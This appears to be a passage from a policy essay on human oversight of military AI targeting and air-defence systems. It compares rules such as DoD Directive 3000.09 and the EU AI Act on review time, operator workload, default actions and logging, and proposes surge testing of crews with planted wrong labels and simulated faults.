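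The benefit of adding a second reviewer depends on how independent the two people's mistakes are. If each approves 20% of wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both approve the same wrong match only 4% of the time. But suppose 10% of wrong matches are so convincing that everyone approves them, and each person approves about 11% of the rest. Each still approves about 20% overall, but they both approve the same wrong match about 11% of the time. Two people looking at the same outdated photograph of a barracks would have this problem.

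Double confirmation also takes more operator time. Two operators who split a queue can handle nearly twice as many cases as one, but if both must judge every case, they can handle no more than one operator could. The rule would therefore suit target lists much better than air defence during a raid.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian systems, it was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 put the date back to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Armed forces therefore can't yet learn much from how companies have complied.

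### What the texts leave out

The table compares the texts on five measures that would directly affect an overloaded operator.

| Text | Minimum review time | Limit on cases per operator | Default action | Stop function | Record of expired cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No | No | Partly: stop or ask outside the set time or area | Yes | No, only general data collection |
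| June 2026 order | No | No | No | Partly: ability to take corrective action | No |
| Senate committee draft (June 2026) | None reported | None reported | Partly: fail-safes for manual control | Yes | Partly: failures and near misses |
| Additional Protocol I | No | No | Partly: presume civilian status in case of doubt | Partly: duty to cancel, but no required control | No |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Partly: no action on an unconfirmed biometric match | Yes | Partly: automatic logs |

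The texts come closest to agreement on a stop function, which is the easiest measure to write into a rule because an inspector can look for the control and try it. But it helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and that depends largely on review time and workload, the two columns that are empty.

In the earlier queueing example, an operator who received 1.8 cases a minute gave 67% of answers too late. None of the texts in force specifically prohibits that workload. A critic could argue that the workload doesn't allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but would have no agreed standard to prove this against.

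### Testing a crew under a surge

Testers can supply the missing standard by measuring what happens to the crew's decisions. Directive 3000.09 already requires tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) sets standards for these tests and for collecting data after fielding. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, so it may not have the staff to do more.

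A surge trial should use an ordinary crew with ordinary training, at the end of a watch as well as the start. Testers would raise the number of tracks in steps until more cases expired than the force could accept. A trial at the average workload isn't enough, because a system could meet a 20% limit on late answers on an average day and fail it badly in a raid. The operator in the queueing example answers 14% of cases late at one case a minute.

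The test also has to include events the crew doesn't expect, because a crew that has rehearsed the scenario may already know which track is the airliner. Hawley reported that Patriot crews were still making errors like those of 2003 when operational tests departed from the script.

Testers should count raids as well as cases, because cases within a raid are not independent: one slow decision delays all those behind it. A crew that fails in one raid in ten still has a 59% chance of getting through five trial raids without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence would take 29 successful raids in a row. Few forces could stage 29 live raids, but a crew could face them in a simulator over several weeks.

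### Known cases and bad data

In a trial, testers know the true identity of every track, so they can plant wrong labels and see which ones the crew approves. They should also include correct labels, because otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

The most useful comparison is between quiet periods and surges. Suppose a crew approves 5% of wrong labels when it has plenty of time and 20% during a raid. Testers would need about 75 wrong labels in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only ten in each, they could easily conclude that pressure made no difference. Testers can spread the cases over several sessions and crews so that wrong labels don't become common enough for crews to start looking for them.

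Equipment faults also cause accidents, and tests with working equipment miss them. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys, degraded communications and faulty human-machine interaction, all of which testers could simulate. They could also recreate specific faults from past accidents, such as a friendly aircraft's transponder not working (the Tornado), IFF working only intermittently (USS Gettysburg) or a radar's bearings being off by 107 degrees (the shootdown of flight 752).

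Each trial should check whether the system takes the intended default action and whether the crew realises that its evidence has become unreliable. Engineers can test the first without a crew by cutting the link before a handoff, during review, after approval and after launch, but they need people to test the second. Reliability information helped participants in the soldier identification experiment, and a field trial could test whether an alert such as "IFF intermittent" also helps a working crew.

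Testers should also combine faults in a single test. The Patriot crew in Kuwait faced a silent transponder, broad classification criteria and a poor link to headquarters at the same time. Passing a separate test for each problem would not show that a crew could cope with all three together.

### Logs of waiting and expired cases

Trials are rare and crews know they are being watched during them, so testers also need records from normal operations. For each handoff, the system could log when the case arrived, when an operator opened it, which evidence they viewed, and when they answered. If the case expired, the system should also log what it did and whether the operator was busy, had missed the alert or had lost the link.

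The directive requires data collection after initial operational testing, as the test office directs, and monitoring for changes that call for more tests. The office could therefore ask for these records without a new law. The EU AI Act goes further for remote biometric identification by requiring logs that identify the people who verified each match. An equivalent military record would have helped in the Iraqi case, where US Central Command could not determine whether AI had played a part in a strike.

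Leaving out expired cases would make an overloaded crew look fast. Suppose operators answer 40 cases in an average of 30 seconds, and another 60 expire at two minutes. Counting the expired cases at two minutes each raises the average from 30 seconds to 84. More importantly, 60% of the cases got no answer.

Logs can show that operators never opened the recent satellite image, or that half the approvals took less than five seconds, so investigators know which cases to examine. They still can't tell from the logs whether an answer was right until somebody establishes what the target was. Crews may behave differently if they expect superiors to punish every slow answer, so a force should use the logs first to fix staffing and software.

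### Should the law set numbers?

Military officials can reasonably object that no single set of numbers would suit every mission. Requiring a minute of review would make many missile defences useless, yet a minute is far too short to find out whether a building has become a school. The proposal for a five-second minimum needed exemptions for the fastest attacks for this reason. Similarly, a limit of one case a minute might be too strict for simple tracks and too loose for difficult ones. Legislators would also struggle to keep the numbers current as sensors and classifiers improve.

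The law could instead require each force to set its own numbers for each system and mission, and then test against them. Directive 3000.09 already takes this approach to time and area. It requires the limits to match the commander's intent, without fixing how long a weapon may search, and a system that can't stay within them must stop or ask for operator input. The law could similarly require a force to record, before fielding a system, the shortest acceptable review time, the highest workload per operator, the timeout, the default action and the share of cases that may expire.

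A commander could still exceed the limits in an emergency, but would have to record the reason. Congress already receives notice of waivers to the senior review, with a classified annex if necessary. The same process could keep the limits secret, so that an enemy couldn't use them to work out how many decoys would overload a crew.

A force might choose lenient numbers, but independent testers could then object if, for example, it allowed two minutes for a check that takes half an hour in trials. They can't do this when no number exists. Crews might also meet a minimum review time by leaving a case open without reading it, so the share of planted errors that a crew approves is a better measure of compliance than the time it spends on each case.
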